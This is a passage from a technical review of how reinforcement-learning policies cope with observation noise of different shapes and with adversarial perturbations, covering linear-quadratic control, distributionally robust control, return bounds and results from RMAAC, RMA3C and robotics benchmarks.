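Thresholds can reverse the ranking of the shapes, as the following example shows. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until an error larger than some threshold, in either direction, sends it over a cliff. It earns nothing on that step or any later one. Errors are independent and γ = 0.95, so an agent that never falls has a return of 20. The table gives the three shapes in the order uniform, Gaussian, Laplace, all with standard deviation σ.

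| Threshold | Chance of a fall at each step | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 42%, 32%, 24% | 1.3, 1.9, 2.7 |
| 1.5σ | 13.4%, 13.4%, 12.0% | 4.9, 4.9, 5.4 |
| 2σ | 0%, 4.6%, 5.9% | 20, 10.2, 8.9 |
| 3σ | 0%, 0.27%, 1.44% | 20, 19.0, 15.5 |
| 4σ | 0%, 0.006%, 0.35% | 20, 20.0, 18.7 |

With the cliff at 1σ, uniform noise is the most dangerous and Laplace the least. From 2σ upwards the order reverses, since uniform errors never exceed 1.73σ. Around 1.5σ the three are nearly equal, so a tester who placed the cliff there would conclude that shape hardly matters.

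Small differences in the chance of a fall at each step add up over an episode. With the threshold at 3σ, the chance of at least one fall in 25 steps is zero for uniform noise, about 6.5% for Gaussian and about 30% for Laplace.

This can produce a large transfer gap at equal variance. Suppose the agent can choose how far from the cliff to work, and training under uniform noise teaches it that 2σ is safe. Under Laplace noise, that policy would have a return of 8.9. If working farther away doesn't itself lower the return, a policy trained on Laplace noise might stay 4σ away and get 18.7, a gap of 9.8 out of a possible 20. Falls at 2σ were impossible under uniform noise, so the gap doesn't mean the first policy was badly trained.

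The shape of single errors matters much less if harm builds up over many steps. The cart that corrects a tenth of the indicated distance has a position that is a weighted sum of many past errors, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. The kurtosis of the cart's position is about 3.3 under Laplace noise and 2.9 under uniform noise, compared with 6 and 1.8 for the errors themselves. Suppose the walls are three standard deviations of the cart's position from the centre line. At any given time in a long trip, the chance of being at least that far out is roughly 0.2% under uniform noise, 0.27% under Gaussian and 0.5% under Laplace. The ratio of Laplace to Gaussian is still nearly two, but for single errors it is more than five.

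The shape of the noise matters when a single bad reading can do damage, as when a policy makes an irreversible decision based on one reading. When a gentle policy acts in a slow environment, errors average out over many readings, and only the size of the noise matters.

### Linear control with quadratic cost

Shape drops out completely, at any size of noise, if the controller is linear and the cost is quadratic. The cart shows why. If it corrects a fraction k of the indicated distance, its position follows

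sₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)sₜ − kxₜ.

Square both sides and take averages. The product of sₜ and xₜ averages to zero because the new error has mean zero and is independent of the current position. Writing V for the average of s², this leaves

Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)²Vₜ + k²σ²,

which settles at V = kσ²/(2 − k) for any k between 0 and 2. Nothing in this calculation requires small noise, and only the variance of x appears. The average squared correction, k²(V + σ²), also depends only on variances. Any cost that adds these two squares with fixed weights is therefore the same under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise of equal variance.

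The formula also shows why hardening against observation noise is worthwhile even when the noise is small. Without noise, the best choice is k = 1, which returns the cart to the centre in one step. With noise, k = 1 gives V = σ², while k = 0.1 gives 0.053σ². The benefit of a smaller k is thus proportional to σ² and does not depend on the noise's shape. Noise that pushes the system itself has a different effect. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Parunandi and colleagues, 2020) expands the cost of controlling smooth nonlinear systems under small Gaussian disturbances to the motion. It proves that the best policies for the noiseless and noisy systems match up to and including the σ² term. In that setting, training with small noise of any shape brings little benefit.

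The general linear-quadratic problem has a state that changes linearly with the action and a disturbance v, readings that are linear in the state plus an error w, and a cost that is quadratic in states and actions. Schöbi, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions*, write the expected cost of any linear policy as

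J = tr(PₓΣₓ) + tr(PᵥΣᵥ) + tr(P_wΣ_w),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Σ matrices are the covariances of the starting state, the disturbances and the reading errors, and the P matrices depend only on the system, the cost and the policy. The formula assumes independent noise with mean zero. If two kinds of noise have the same means and covariances, a fixed linear policy has exactly the same cost under both.

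Even so, the transfer gap need not be zero, because the specialist may be nonlinear. Suppose a parked cart estimates its position from 25 readings with independent uniform errors of up to 0.3 m. The average of the readings, a linear estimate, has a standard deviation of 3.5 cm. The midpoint between the largest and smallest readings has a standard deviation of only 1.6 cm, because uniform errors have a hard limit and the extreme readings tend to fall close to it. For Laplace noise, the median of many readings has about half the variance of their average. A linear controller hardened on Gaussian noise would keep its Gaussian-noise score under either of these noises, but a specialist would do better.

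Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, explain where this advantage comes from. With independent noise of mean zero, the best policy always multiplies an estimate of the state by a fixed matrix that doesn't depend on the noise. The estimate is the average state given all readings so far, and it is the only part of the policy that depends on the shape of the noise. For Gaussian noise, it is a linear function of the readings, and a standard algorithm, the Kalman filter, computes it efficiently. They prove that computing it exactly for general noise is intractable, even in a one-step problem with a uniform disturbance over a many-sided region. A perfect specialist may therefore exist in theory but be impossible to build, and the measured gap will depend on how close the trained specialist comes to it.

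If a test only checks whether a policy's score changes when the shape of the noise changes, the linear controller would pass perfectly, even though a much better controller was available for some shapes.

### The worst noise in a stated set

A designer who doesn't know the noise distribution exactly can choose a set of plausible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and look for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost over that set. This is distributionally robust control. Schöbi and colleagues use the set of all distributions within a Wasserstein distance r of a Gaussian reference. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square amount by which the possible errors must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

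They prove that a linear policy has the lowest worst-case cost, even when nonlinear policies are allowed, and that the worst noise in the set is Gaussian. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The dynamics and the readings are linear, and the cost is quadratic.
- The starting state, all disturbances and all reading errors are independent and have mean zero.
- The disturbances have the same distribution at every step, and so do the reading errors.
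- The reference is Gaussian with mean zero, with some noise in every direction.

The proof bounds the worst-case cost from above and below using two simpler problems. The upper bound comes from restricting the designer to linear policies, for which the cost depends only on covariances. The lower bound comes from restricting the noise to Gaussians. A linear policy is optimal against Gaussian noise, so again only covariances matter. Both restrictions lead to the same game between a linear policy and a covariance matrix, and a minimax theorem shows that the two bounds are equal.

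The guarantee also covers the non-Gaussian distributions in the set. For a reference with standard deviation 1, Schöbi and colleagues show that the uniform, Laplace and logistic distributions of variance 1 all lie within a radius of 0.25. The worst case in one dimension is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.25, which has 56% more variance than the reference. An opponent who could choose any noise in this set would use the whole radius to increase the variance, because changing the shape at fixed variance does not affect a linear policy. The designer covers the other shapes by preparing for more noise than any of them contains. Laplace noise with parameter 1, which He and colleagues used, is outside this set because its standard deviation of 1.41 puts it at least 0.41 from the reference.

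Taşkesen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for several other ways of measuring distance, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In all of them, the worst noise is a Gaussian with inflated covariance, so in practice they suggest scaling up the covariance of the expected noise and designing for that. How much to scale depends on the measure. A Kullback–Leibler set just large enough to contain uniform noise of variance 1 also contains a Gaussian with a variance of about 2.1, so covering uniform noise this way means preparing for about twice its variance. All the sets exclude noise with infinite variance, which would make the quadratic cost infinite.

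The guarantee by Schöbi and colleagues requires the noise to have mean zero. In their two-step example, the best policy against the worst mean-zero noise has a cost of 28, which rises to 33.25 if the disturbances and reading errors may have non-zero means within the same radius. Assuming too much variation in the noise can also raise the worst-case cost. In another two-step example, where the noise stays the same over time, a policy designed for such noise has a worst-case cost of 372, compared with 391 for a policy that also guards against changes between steps.

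Schöbi and colleagues also tested their controller on a simulated inverted pendulum, whose true dynamics are nonlinear, in more than 6,000 random scenarios with 500 episodes each. Their controller avoided many of the worst results of one designed only for the reference noise, though the latter could do better when the reference was accurate. The true noise was Gaussian in every scenario, so the experiment supports robustness to a wrong covariance, while the claim about other noise shapes depends on the theorem.

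Gaussian noise is not the worst case in every set of noise distributions. A classical problem in robust statistics is to estimate a true value from many measurements when most errors are Gaussian but a fixed share comes from an unknown symmetric distribution with no limit on its variance. The worst distribution in this set, called the least favourable distribution, is Gaussian in the middle and has exponential tails like those of Laplace noise. If the unknown share is 5%, the tails begin at about 1.4 standard deviations. The best estimator gives full weight to errors up to that point and caps the influence of larger ones. Heavier tails would do less harm, because extreme errors are easy to recognise and the estimator caps their influence.

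A linear policy has no such cap. If 1% of the reading errors have a standard deviation 30 times the usual one, the overall variance is ten times larger, and so is the part of the cost that comes from reading errors. The Gaussian result holds for sets of noise distributions that limit the variance. A designer who expects occasional sensor failures should choose a set that allows them and a policy that discounts extreme readings.

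### A bound for any pair of noises

Without smoothness or linearity, we can still bound the difference in returns using the overlap between the two noise distributions, f and g. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let τ be the largest total variation distance between f and g at each step, taken over all states. Suppose the errors at different steps are independent.

1. Run the same policy twice from the same starting state, once under f and once under g. While the two runs are identical, one can pair their random draws so that both policies receive the same reading with probability at least 1 − τ.
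2. As long as the readings agree, the runs take the same actions and reach the same states. By step t, counting from zero, the policy has used t + 1 readings, so the probability that the runs have separated is at most (t + 1)τ.
3. Runs that have separated can differ in reward by at most 1 per step. The difference in expected return is therefore at most τ(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = τ/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.95, the discount factor that He and colleagues used, the bound equals 400τ. No return can exceed 20, so the bound is useless once τ is above 0.05.

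All three pairs of standard shapes have a τ above that limit. At equal variance, τ is 0.14 between Gaussian and Laplace noise, 0.20 between Gaussian and uniform, and 0.31 between Laplace and uniform. These figures are for a single coordinate, and τ is larger if several coordinates have independent noise.

The same bound follows from the simulation lemma, a standard result about running one policy in two slightly different environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why it is so loose: it lets the error in the probabilities accumulate until it exceeds the total probability of 1. In the derivation above, this happens when (t + 1)τ passes 1. Using the exact probability that the runs have stayed together, (1 − τ)^(t+1), gives instead

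τ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − τ))],

which agrees with their improved bound and never exceeds the maximum return. For γ = 0.95 and τ = 0.05, it is 10.3 instead of 20. For Gaussian against Laplace noise, it is 15.3, so a policy might still lose about three quarters of the maximum return.

Lobel and Parr also prove that no better bound exists if one knows only γ and the size of the mismatch. Their proof uses an environment much like the cliff above, where one wrong move ends all reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that further progress must come from something other than a tighter analysis of this kind.

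Knowing something about the policy can tighten the bound. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed policy combined with a fixed corruption of its observations is equivalent to a single policy that acts on the true state. For a policy without memory, we can therefore replace τ with the distance between the resulting action probabilities, which is never larger. For the cart that steers left or right by the sign of its reading, replacing Gaussian noise with Laplace noise of equal variance changes the action probabilities by at most 0.062, and the improved bound drops from 15.3 to 11.4. The bound is smaller still for a policy that responds less to its observations.

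The bound also fails to improve as the noise gets smaller. Shrinking two distributions by the same factor leaves their overlap unchanged, so τ between Gaussian and Laplace noise is 0.14 whether the errors are a metre or a micrometre. The Wasserstein distance does shrink in proportion to the errors, but it gives a useful bound on the return only if the policy and environment respond smoothly to small changes, and the walkers that Young and Pugeault studied did not.

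## Does training against the worst case protect against weaker adversaries and random noise?

In principle, training against the worst case protects against weaker adversaries and random noise within the same set of corruptions, because a policy earns at least as much return under any corruption in the set as under the most damaging one. This argument doesn't require a smooth loss, a linear controller or overlap between noise distributions. But it guarantees only a minimum return, which an unhardened policy may well exceed, and its premises are hard to meet with neural networks.

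### The minimax argument

Let C be a set of corruption rules, such as all rules that keep every observation within ε of the true state. Let w(π) be the lowest return that policy π earns under any rule in C. The argument then runs:

1. Training finds a policy H whose worst-case return w(H) is the highest possible. Call this value v.
2. The test noise g is one of the rules in C.
3. No rule in C brings H below v, so J(H, g) ≥ v.

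Every policy has a floor of this kind. An unhardened policy's floor may just be very low, and hardening raises it.

Besides deliberate attacks, C includes uniform random noise within ε, half-trained adversaries that stay within the budget, and perfect observations, because the true state normally counts as an allowed observation. Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that the worst adversary for a fixed, memoryless policy can be deterministic, so drawing errors at random from within the budget can't do more damage than that adversary.

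The floor also limits the transfer gap to at most J_max − v, because no specialist can earn more than J_max, the best return available with perfect observations. Every other policy earns v or less under some rule in C, but that rule may not be the test noise, so we can conclude little about how H compares with other policies.

### A game in which the hardened players ignore their sensors

He et al. built a small game in which two players each choose 0 or 1 at every step. In one state, both players earn 1 if their choices match, and in the other, both earn 1 if their choices differ. The state switches after each success and stays the same after a failure. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, players who always succeed have a return of 100.

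In one ordinary equilibrium, the first player always chooses 1, while the second chooses 1 in the matching state and 0 in the other. If each player faces an adversary that swaps the observed state with probability p, only the second player's errors affect the outcome, because the first player ignores its observation. The pair succeeds with probability 1 − p at each step, for a return of 100(1 − p).

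In the robust equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability. They succeed half the time whatever they observe, so their return is 50 for every p. The specialist in the table is the best memoryless pair for a known p. When p is above one half, its second player does the opposite of what the observation indicates.

| Swap probability p | Ordinary pair | Robust pair | Specialist | Transfer gap of the robust pair |
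|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The robust pair earns a higher return than the ordinary pair only when p exceeds one half. He and colleagues tested the policies only in that range, against what they call strong adversaries, and found that the robust pair kept its return while the ordinary pair lost more and more. When p is below one half, the ordinary pair earns more, and with no adversary the robust pair earns only half the possible return.

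The size of C therefore matters a lot. If a designer knew that p could never exceed 0.3, the ordinary pair would score at least 70, while the random pair would still score 50. Preparing for an adversary that can't occur would lower the score by 20 points in the worst case and 50 in the best.

The value of 50 also depends on the players having no memory. Suppose the first player always chooses 1 and the second ignores its observations and alternates between 1 and 0. Each success switches the state just as the second player switches its choice. If the pair starts out of step, it fails once and stays in step from then on, so the pair's return is at least 99 against every adversary. The best worst-case policy without memory can therefore do far worse than a simple policy with memory.

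### When the test noise leaves the set

Gaussian and Laplace noise can exceed any budget, but a weaker guarantee still holds if large errors are rare enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and J_max, and the noise exceeds the budget at some point in an episode with probability δ. Until that happens, the episode runs exactly as it would if the noise were clipped to the budget, and the clipped noise is in C. The expected return is therefore at least v − δ·J_max.

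The guarantee is useful only if δ is small over a whole episode and all coordinates. Ant's state has 111 coordinates, so an episode of 1,000 steps involves 111,000 errors. If they are independent, keeping δ at 1% requires a budget of about 5.4 standard deviations for Gaussian noise and 11.5, roughly twice as much, for Laplace noise of the same variance.

Even small, ordinary changes in a camera image can fall outside the perturbation set. Making an Atari frame 10% brighter changes a mid-grey pixel by about 13/255 of the brightness range, 13 times the budget that Zhang and colleagues used. A policy may still cope with such a change, but the minimax argument gives no reason to expect it. The argument also gives no reason to expect RMAAC's lead against the checkpoint adversary, because that adversary's Gaussian draws often exceeded the budget.

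### When the training adversary is not the worst one

Finding the worst rule in C is itself a learning problem, and a tester has only the worst rule found so far. On Ant, a policy trained with the penalty on changes of action had a return of 3412 under the strongest attack from the 2020 paper and 2511 under the learned adversary from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The unhardened policy's returns under the same two attacks were 268 and −872. Measured worst-case returns are therefore upper limits on the true worst-case return, and a better attack may lower them again.

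For agents with a short list of actions, Zhang and colleagues can sometimes prove, without searching for attacks, that no corruption within ε changes the chosen action. They do this by computing limits on the network's output. If every action in an episode is certified this way, the agent acts as it would on clean observations, whether the corruption within ε is random noise or a strong attack.

Training against a single fixed adversary can overfit the policy to that adversary, even if the adversary does great damage to the original policy. For the cart whose sensor always reads 0.3 m too far left, the best response is to add 0.3 m to every reading, and the cart then drives perfectly. Once the adversary is gone, the cart still adds 0.3 m, steers towards a point 0.3 m left of centre and hits the wall. In the two-player game, a pair trained only at p = 1 learns to reverse its observations,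 so it earns 100 under attack and nothing on clean observations. A weaker adversary isn't an easier case for such a policy, because the policy depends on the error being there.

The robotics experiments may show a similar problem with training against the weak attack based on the agent's own value estimates. In the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the lowest return on Hopper across six kinds of attack fell from 636 without any hardening to 291 after this training. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it fell from 1086 to 733. The training did help on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the lowest return rose from −660 to 447.

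These losses may not all come from overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues applied a similar attack at every training step, the Hopper policy had a return of 6.1 both on clean observations and under random noise, so it had barely learned the task.

Changing the adversary during training makes a fixed correction less useful. In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues switched between training the agent and training the adversary after every update, so the agent never trained against the same opponent for long. Zhou and colleagues' randomised adversary serves the same purpose. In the cart example, an adversary that shifts the reading left on some trips and right on others would stop the cart from relying on either shift.

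### When training finds no equilibrium

He and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists, meaning that no agent and no adversary can do better by changing its own policy. The theorem has these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, actions and adversary choices.
- Rewards are bounded, and the rules of the environment don't change over time.
- In any given state, each choice by the adversary produces a different observation, and together these choices can produce every possible observation.
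- All agents share one reward.

The two-player game satisfies all of these conditions. The tasks used to test RMAAC don't, because their positions are continuous and, with Gaussian noise, the adversary's choices no longer correspond one-to-one with observations. Predator-prey fails another condition because its two sides have opposing rewards.

The theorem seems to need a condition beyond its assumptions. Suppose one agent faces a light that is permanently red or permanently green. The agent earns 1 at each step for pressing the button of the same colour, and an adversary may swap the colour it sees. In an equilibrium, a single policy must be the best response from both starting states. If some observation can occur under either colour, the best button to press after it depends on the light's true colour, so no policy is best from both states. If the observations reveal the colour, the agent's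 best response always succeeds, and the adversary would gain by changing its rule. There is no equilibrium in either case. The two-player game avoids this problem because a player whose partner chooses at random succeeds half the time whatever it does.

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, which shares several authors with the paper by He and colleagues, identifies the general difficulty: each state may have its own equilibrium, and these equilibria can require different behaviour after the same observation. The paper replaces the equilibrium with a policy that maximises the worst-case return averaged over starting states, and proves that such a policy always exists when states and actions are finite. The guarantee covers only the average, so the policy can still fail from some starting states. If the light is red in 90% of episodes, the best policy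 by this measure always presses red, succeeds in 90% of episodes and gets no reward in the rest.

Even if a solution exists, training may not reach it. For the two-player game, He and colleagues used a table of 32 values per player and solved a small game exactly at every step. After 7,000 steps the values had settled at 49.99, close to the theoretical value of 50. They don't expect this method to work for very large problems, because computing an equilibrium is hard even for games with a single round of simultaneous choices. RMAAC instead uses neural networks and simultaneous gradient steps, and the convergence proof for the table method doesn't apply to it.

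Gradient steps can move away from the solution even in a simple game. Suppose the adversary chooses x to lower the product xy while the agent chooses y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take steps of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, so x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the distance from the solution doubles after about 140 steps. Real training adds features that may prevent this spiral, but *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* acknowledges that its gradient method, RMA3C, is not guaranteed to converge.

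Some types of policy also can't represent the robust solution. Zhang and colleagues proved that a randomised policy sometimes has a better worst case than any deterministic one. In the two-player game, no deterministic, memoryless pair has a worst-case return above 1, while the random pair has a worst-case return of 50. The version of RMAAC that He and colleagues describe step by step uses deterministic policies, so it couldn't represent the robust equilibrium of their game.

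### Why random errors seldom point the wrong way

These failures don't mean that a policy will do badly under random noise. Random noise is often mild, whether or not the policy was hardened, because its errors in different coordinates mostly cancel. Noise does the most damage when the errors in all coordinates push the action in the same direction.

Suppose an action is an equally weighted sum of d observation coordinates, and each coordinate may be off by up to ε. The worst error changes the action by d·ε times the weight. With independent uniform errors, the typical change (one standard deviation) is √(d/3)·ε times the weight. The worst change is therefore √(3d) times the typical one, or about 6 times for Hopper's 11 coordinates and 18 times for Ant's 111. If the action depends on just one coordinate, the ratio is 1.7, however many coordinates the observation has.

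Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that a classifier can resist random noise well despite being vulnerable to worst-case errors, provided that the boundary between its categories is not too sharply curved. This condition rules out cases such as a small region of correct answers surrounded by wrong ones, where a change in almost any direction leads to a wrong answer. Their bounds apply to a single decision, so they don't cover harm that builds up over an episode.

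Fawzi and colleagues also analysed an intermediate case, in which an adversary picks the worst error within a randomly chosen subspace. For a flat boundary, an adversary limited to m random directions out of d can achieve about √(m/d) of the full effect with an error of the same length. It achieves about a tenth of the effect with 1% of the directions and half with 25%. An attacker who controls a quarter of the sensors may thus be much closer to a full adversary than to random noise.

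### Returns under random noise and learned attacks

In the robotics experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested hardened and unhardened policies at both extremes, under uniform random noise and against a learned adversary limited to the same budget. They ran 50 episodes per condition and trained a separate adversary against each policy. Each pair of figures below gives the mean return of an unhardened policy, then that of a policy trained with the penalty on changes of action.

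| Task (coordinates) | Clean observations | Random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 3167 / 3705 | 2101 / 2710 | 636 / 1076 |
| Walker2d (17) | 4472 / 4487 | 3007 / 4867 | 1086 / 2908 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 7117 / 3632 | 5486 / 3619 | −660 / 3028 |
| Ant (111) | 5687 / 4292 | 5261 / 4986 | −872 / 2511 |

For the unhardened policies, random noise did 42% as much damage as the learned adversary on Hopper, 43% on Walker2d, 21% on HalfCheetah and 6% on Ant. The geometry predicts a low figure for a task with many coordinates, such as Ant. But the number of coordinates can't fully explain the differences, since Walker2d and HalfCheetah have the same number. Their budgets also differ, with 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah.

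The hardened policy did better than the unhardened one against the learned adversary in all four tasks, but under random noise it did better only on Hopper and Walker2d. The HalfCheetah results resemble those of the two-player game. The hardened policy's return is nearly the same in every column, and under random noise it is almost 1,900 points lower than the unhardened policy's. On Ant, the difference of 275 points under random noise is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance.

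Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often the policy faces the learned attack. If all other episodes have random noise, hardening is worthwhile on HalfCheetah when the attack occurs in more than about 34% of episodes, and on Ant when it occurs in more than about 7.5%. If the other episodes have clean observations instead, the thresholds rise to 49% on HalfCheetah and 29% on Ant.

A hardened policy can also earn less under a weaker corruption than under a stronger one. On Walker2d, the hardened policy earned 4487 on clean observations and 4867 under random noise. On Ant, it earned 4292 and 4986. Both differences are far larger than chance variation over 50 episodes would produce. The minimax argument allows this because it puts the return under every corruption in C above the floor but doesn't rank those returns by the corruption's strength. One possible explanation for the higher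 returns is that the small errors shake the robot out of poor but stable movements.

Zhang and colleagues report the lowest return across six kinds of attack for the policies trained with a learned adversary. Random noise is one of the six, so the average return measured under random noise was at least this high. With memory and the penalty, the lowest return was 1772 on Hopper, 3239 on Walker2d, 4806 on HalfCheetah and 3765 on Ant. It exceeds the unhardened policy's return under random noise only on Walker2d, where the unhardened policy scored 3007 and the difference is about one standard error. On the other tasks, the hardened policy may still have done better than the unhardened one under random noise, but these lower limits alone don't establish that.

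Scores under random noise can differ greatly from one paper to another. The 2020 and 2021 papers give almost identical clean returns for the penalised Hopper policy, 3704 and 3705, with the same small spread, so they probably tested the same policy. But its score under random noise was 3709 in the 2020 paper and 2710 in the 2021 paper, a difference of nearly nine standard errors. The two papers probably applied the noise in different ways, and whatever changed affected the score more than the choice between the penalised and the unhardened policy did in the 2021 test.

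The largest task in the 2020 paper is Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 coordinates. One version of the penalty raised the return from 5271 to 6624 on clean observations and from 5648 to 6614 under random noise, and the policy still scored 6074 under the strongest attack in the paper. The penalty evidently made this task easier to learn. Because the improvement was larger without noise, the score under random noise isn't evidence that the penalty protects against noise.

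### Teams trained against an adversary, tested on random noise within its budget

The RMA3C experiments match the conditions of the minimax argument more closely than the transfer test by He and colleagues does. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* gives the adversary a budget of 1 per coordinate. The random test noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a scale setting of 0.5, cut off at −1 and 1, so it always stays within the budget. The tasks include exchange target, in which each of two agents knows only the other's destination, and three tasks from the RMAAC experiments. The table compares RMA3C with the best of the other teams in each condition, over 2,000 episodes and ten runs.

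| Task | RMA3C, random noise | Best other team, random noise | RMA3C, trained adversary | Best other team, trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −390.2 | −479.0 | −400.8 | −515.9 |
| Exchange target | −46.2 | −54.4 | −50.2 | −70.7 |
| Keep-away | −9.0 | −11.2 | −9.6 | −13.5 |
| Physical deception | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.7 |

RMA3C led in all eight comparisons, and its lead was larger under the trained adversary than under random noise. This is the best evidence so far that adversarial training can help against random noise. As in the RMAAC experiments, the adversary had trained alongside the hardened agents, which probably favoured the other teams.

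The paper's headline figure, a reward up to 46.56% higher under random noise, is less informative because it comes from the comparison with MAPPO, the weakest of the other teams in the exchange target task. Against the best of them in that task, the improvement is 15%. Under the trained adversary in cooperative navigation, RMA3C's lead over the best other team shrank from 22% with three agents to 1.4% with six.

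The other teams seem to have trained on the noise they faced in the test, though the description isn't entirely clear. If so, they were specialists, and RMA3C had a negative transfer gap under random noise in every task. A policy trained on one kind of noise shouldn't beat a well-trained specialist on another, so the specialists must have trained poorly. This is possibly because RMA3C's critic received the true state during training, while MADDPG's critic works from the agents' observations, which may have been noisy. If so, some of RMA3C's lead would come from better information in training rather than from its adversary.

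### Errors that persist over time

An adversary is also weaker if its errors can change only slowly, as they do when a sensor drifts. The minimax argument covers slow errors that stay within ε, since a limit on speed only removes rules from C. Against a memoryless policy, an adversary gains nothing by correlating its errors over time. The current state contains everything that affects the agent's future rewards, so a rule that depends only on the current state can already do the most damage.

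Slowly changing errors can still be nearly as harmful as the worst case. When the cart's sensor reads 0.3 m too far left from the start, the cart travels from the centre line to the wall in 18 steps. If the error can grow by at most 1 cm per step until it reaches 0.3 m, the cart still hits the wall, but after 36 steps. Independent errors of the same maximum size left the cart within a few centimetres of the centre. A policy's score under independent noise is therefore a poor guide to its score under drift, while a true lower bound on its worst-case score holds for both.

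Establishing that floor for policies with memory requires a stronger adversary. If a policy averages its last 20 readings, for instance, an adversary can exploit the average by building up an error gradually. The adversary needs to know what the agent remembers as well as the current state, because both affect the agent's next action. The proof that Zhang and colleagues rely on to find the worst adversary assumes a memoryless policy, yet the policies with the highest measured floors in their experiments have memory. An adversary that tracked the agent's memory might push the returns of those policies lower than the six attacks did.

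## Does training on random noise protect against other noise and against an adversary?

Training with random noise is the simplest way to harden a policy. In the few relevant reinforcement-learning experiments, it helped even when the test noise was several times larger than the training noise. Direct tests with noise of a different shape from the training noise are hard to find in reinforcement learning, and those in image classification gave conflicting results. A simple calculation suggests that training on random noise may provide very little protection against an adversary.

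### Policies that never trained on noise

Noise training should be credited only with the tolerance it adds to what a policy already has. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a suite of more than sixty tasks in which a program can corrupt the observations, rewards, actions or environment. They use one procedure with noise in both training and testing, which produces a policy specialized for that noise, and another with noise only in testing.

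*Robust Gymnasium* trained policies on HalfCheetah with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. Returns fell as the noise grew, and they fell fastest when policies were trained without noise and tested with it. Training with the noise therefore helped, though the paper gives the results only as curves. The comparison also needs some care, because the caption of a similar experiment with noisy rewards describes the reverse procedure, training with noise and testing without it.

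"Gaussian noise" can also mean something unusual in this suite. The code shown in Robust Gymnasium's *Observation Disruptor* documentation draws a single random number and adds it to every coordinate of the observation. Most other studies draw a separate error for each coordinate. If an action depends equally on all 17 of HalfCheetah's coordinates, a shared error moves it about four times (√17) as far as independent errors do. If the action depends on differences between coordinates, the shared error cancels. Two tests can therefore use noise with the same shape, scale and centre and still differ greatly in difficulty.

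Some methods seek robustness without adding noise to the observations. You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for behaving predictably. The total correlation of a sequence of variables x₁, …, xₙ is

C = E[log( p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁)·…·p(xₙ)) )].

Total correlation measures how much information one saves by encoding the whole sequence together instead of each variable separately. A regular gait repeats itself, so its total correlation is high. You et al. can't compute this quantity directly, so they give the agent a bonus based on how well two learned models predict its next internal representation and its next action from the history. An agent with this bonus reacts to small variations in its observations only if doing so earns enough reward.

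They trained without noise on eight simulated control tasks and tested with Gaussian noise at standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.1. Their method had the best combined score, but part of that lead existed without noise. They divided each score by the best method's score on that task. The same calculation on their noise-free scores gives nearly 100% for their method and 90% for soft actor-critic, the algorithm it builds on. A ten-point lead under noise would therefore not show any extra robustness.

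Two single-task comparisons are more useful, but their results conflict. On Walker Stand, the two methods scored almost the same on clean observations (983 and 985), and the predictable policy did better under noise. On Cheetah Run, the predictable policy scored higher on clean observations (874 to 811), but the two were comparable under noise. The best evidence for the method is that strengthening the bonus on Walker Stand improved the score under noise without lowering the clean score.

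### Larger noise and no noise

Rodić's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, tests policies on noise with the same shape as the training noise but a different scale. It compares ordinary PPO policies with policies trained under Gaussian noise, using five training runs for each and 100 test episodes at each noise level. The two tasks are CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps, and driving on a simulated motorway. The thesis gives both 0.1 and 0.2 as the standard deviation of the training noise. The test noise went up to 0.5, so its highest variance was about 6 or 25 times that of the training noise, depending on which figure is correct.

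Training on mild Gaussian noise partly protected policies against much stronger Gaussian noise in both the motorway and CartPole tasks. On the motorway, the ordinary policy's return fell from about 30 on clean observations to 10 under the strongest noise, while the noise-trained policy earned more than 18. On CartPole, the ordinary policy's return fell from nearly 500 to about 160, and the noise-trained policy kept a larger share of its clean return.

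Noise with the same standard deviation distorts some coordinates much more than others. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans by more than 12°, or 0.21 radians, so an error of 0.5 radians is more than twice the limit. For the cart's position, which can range 2.4 units either way, an error of 0.5 is moderate. A policy could do well under this noise by relying more on the cart's position and less on the pole's angle, but this would not help if the position sensor were the noisy one.

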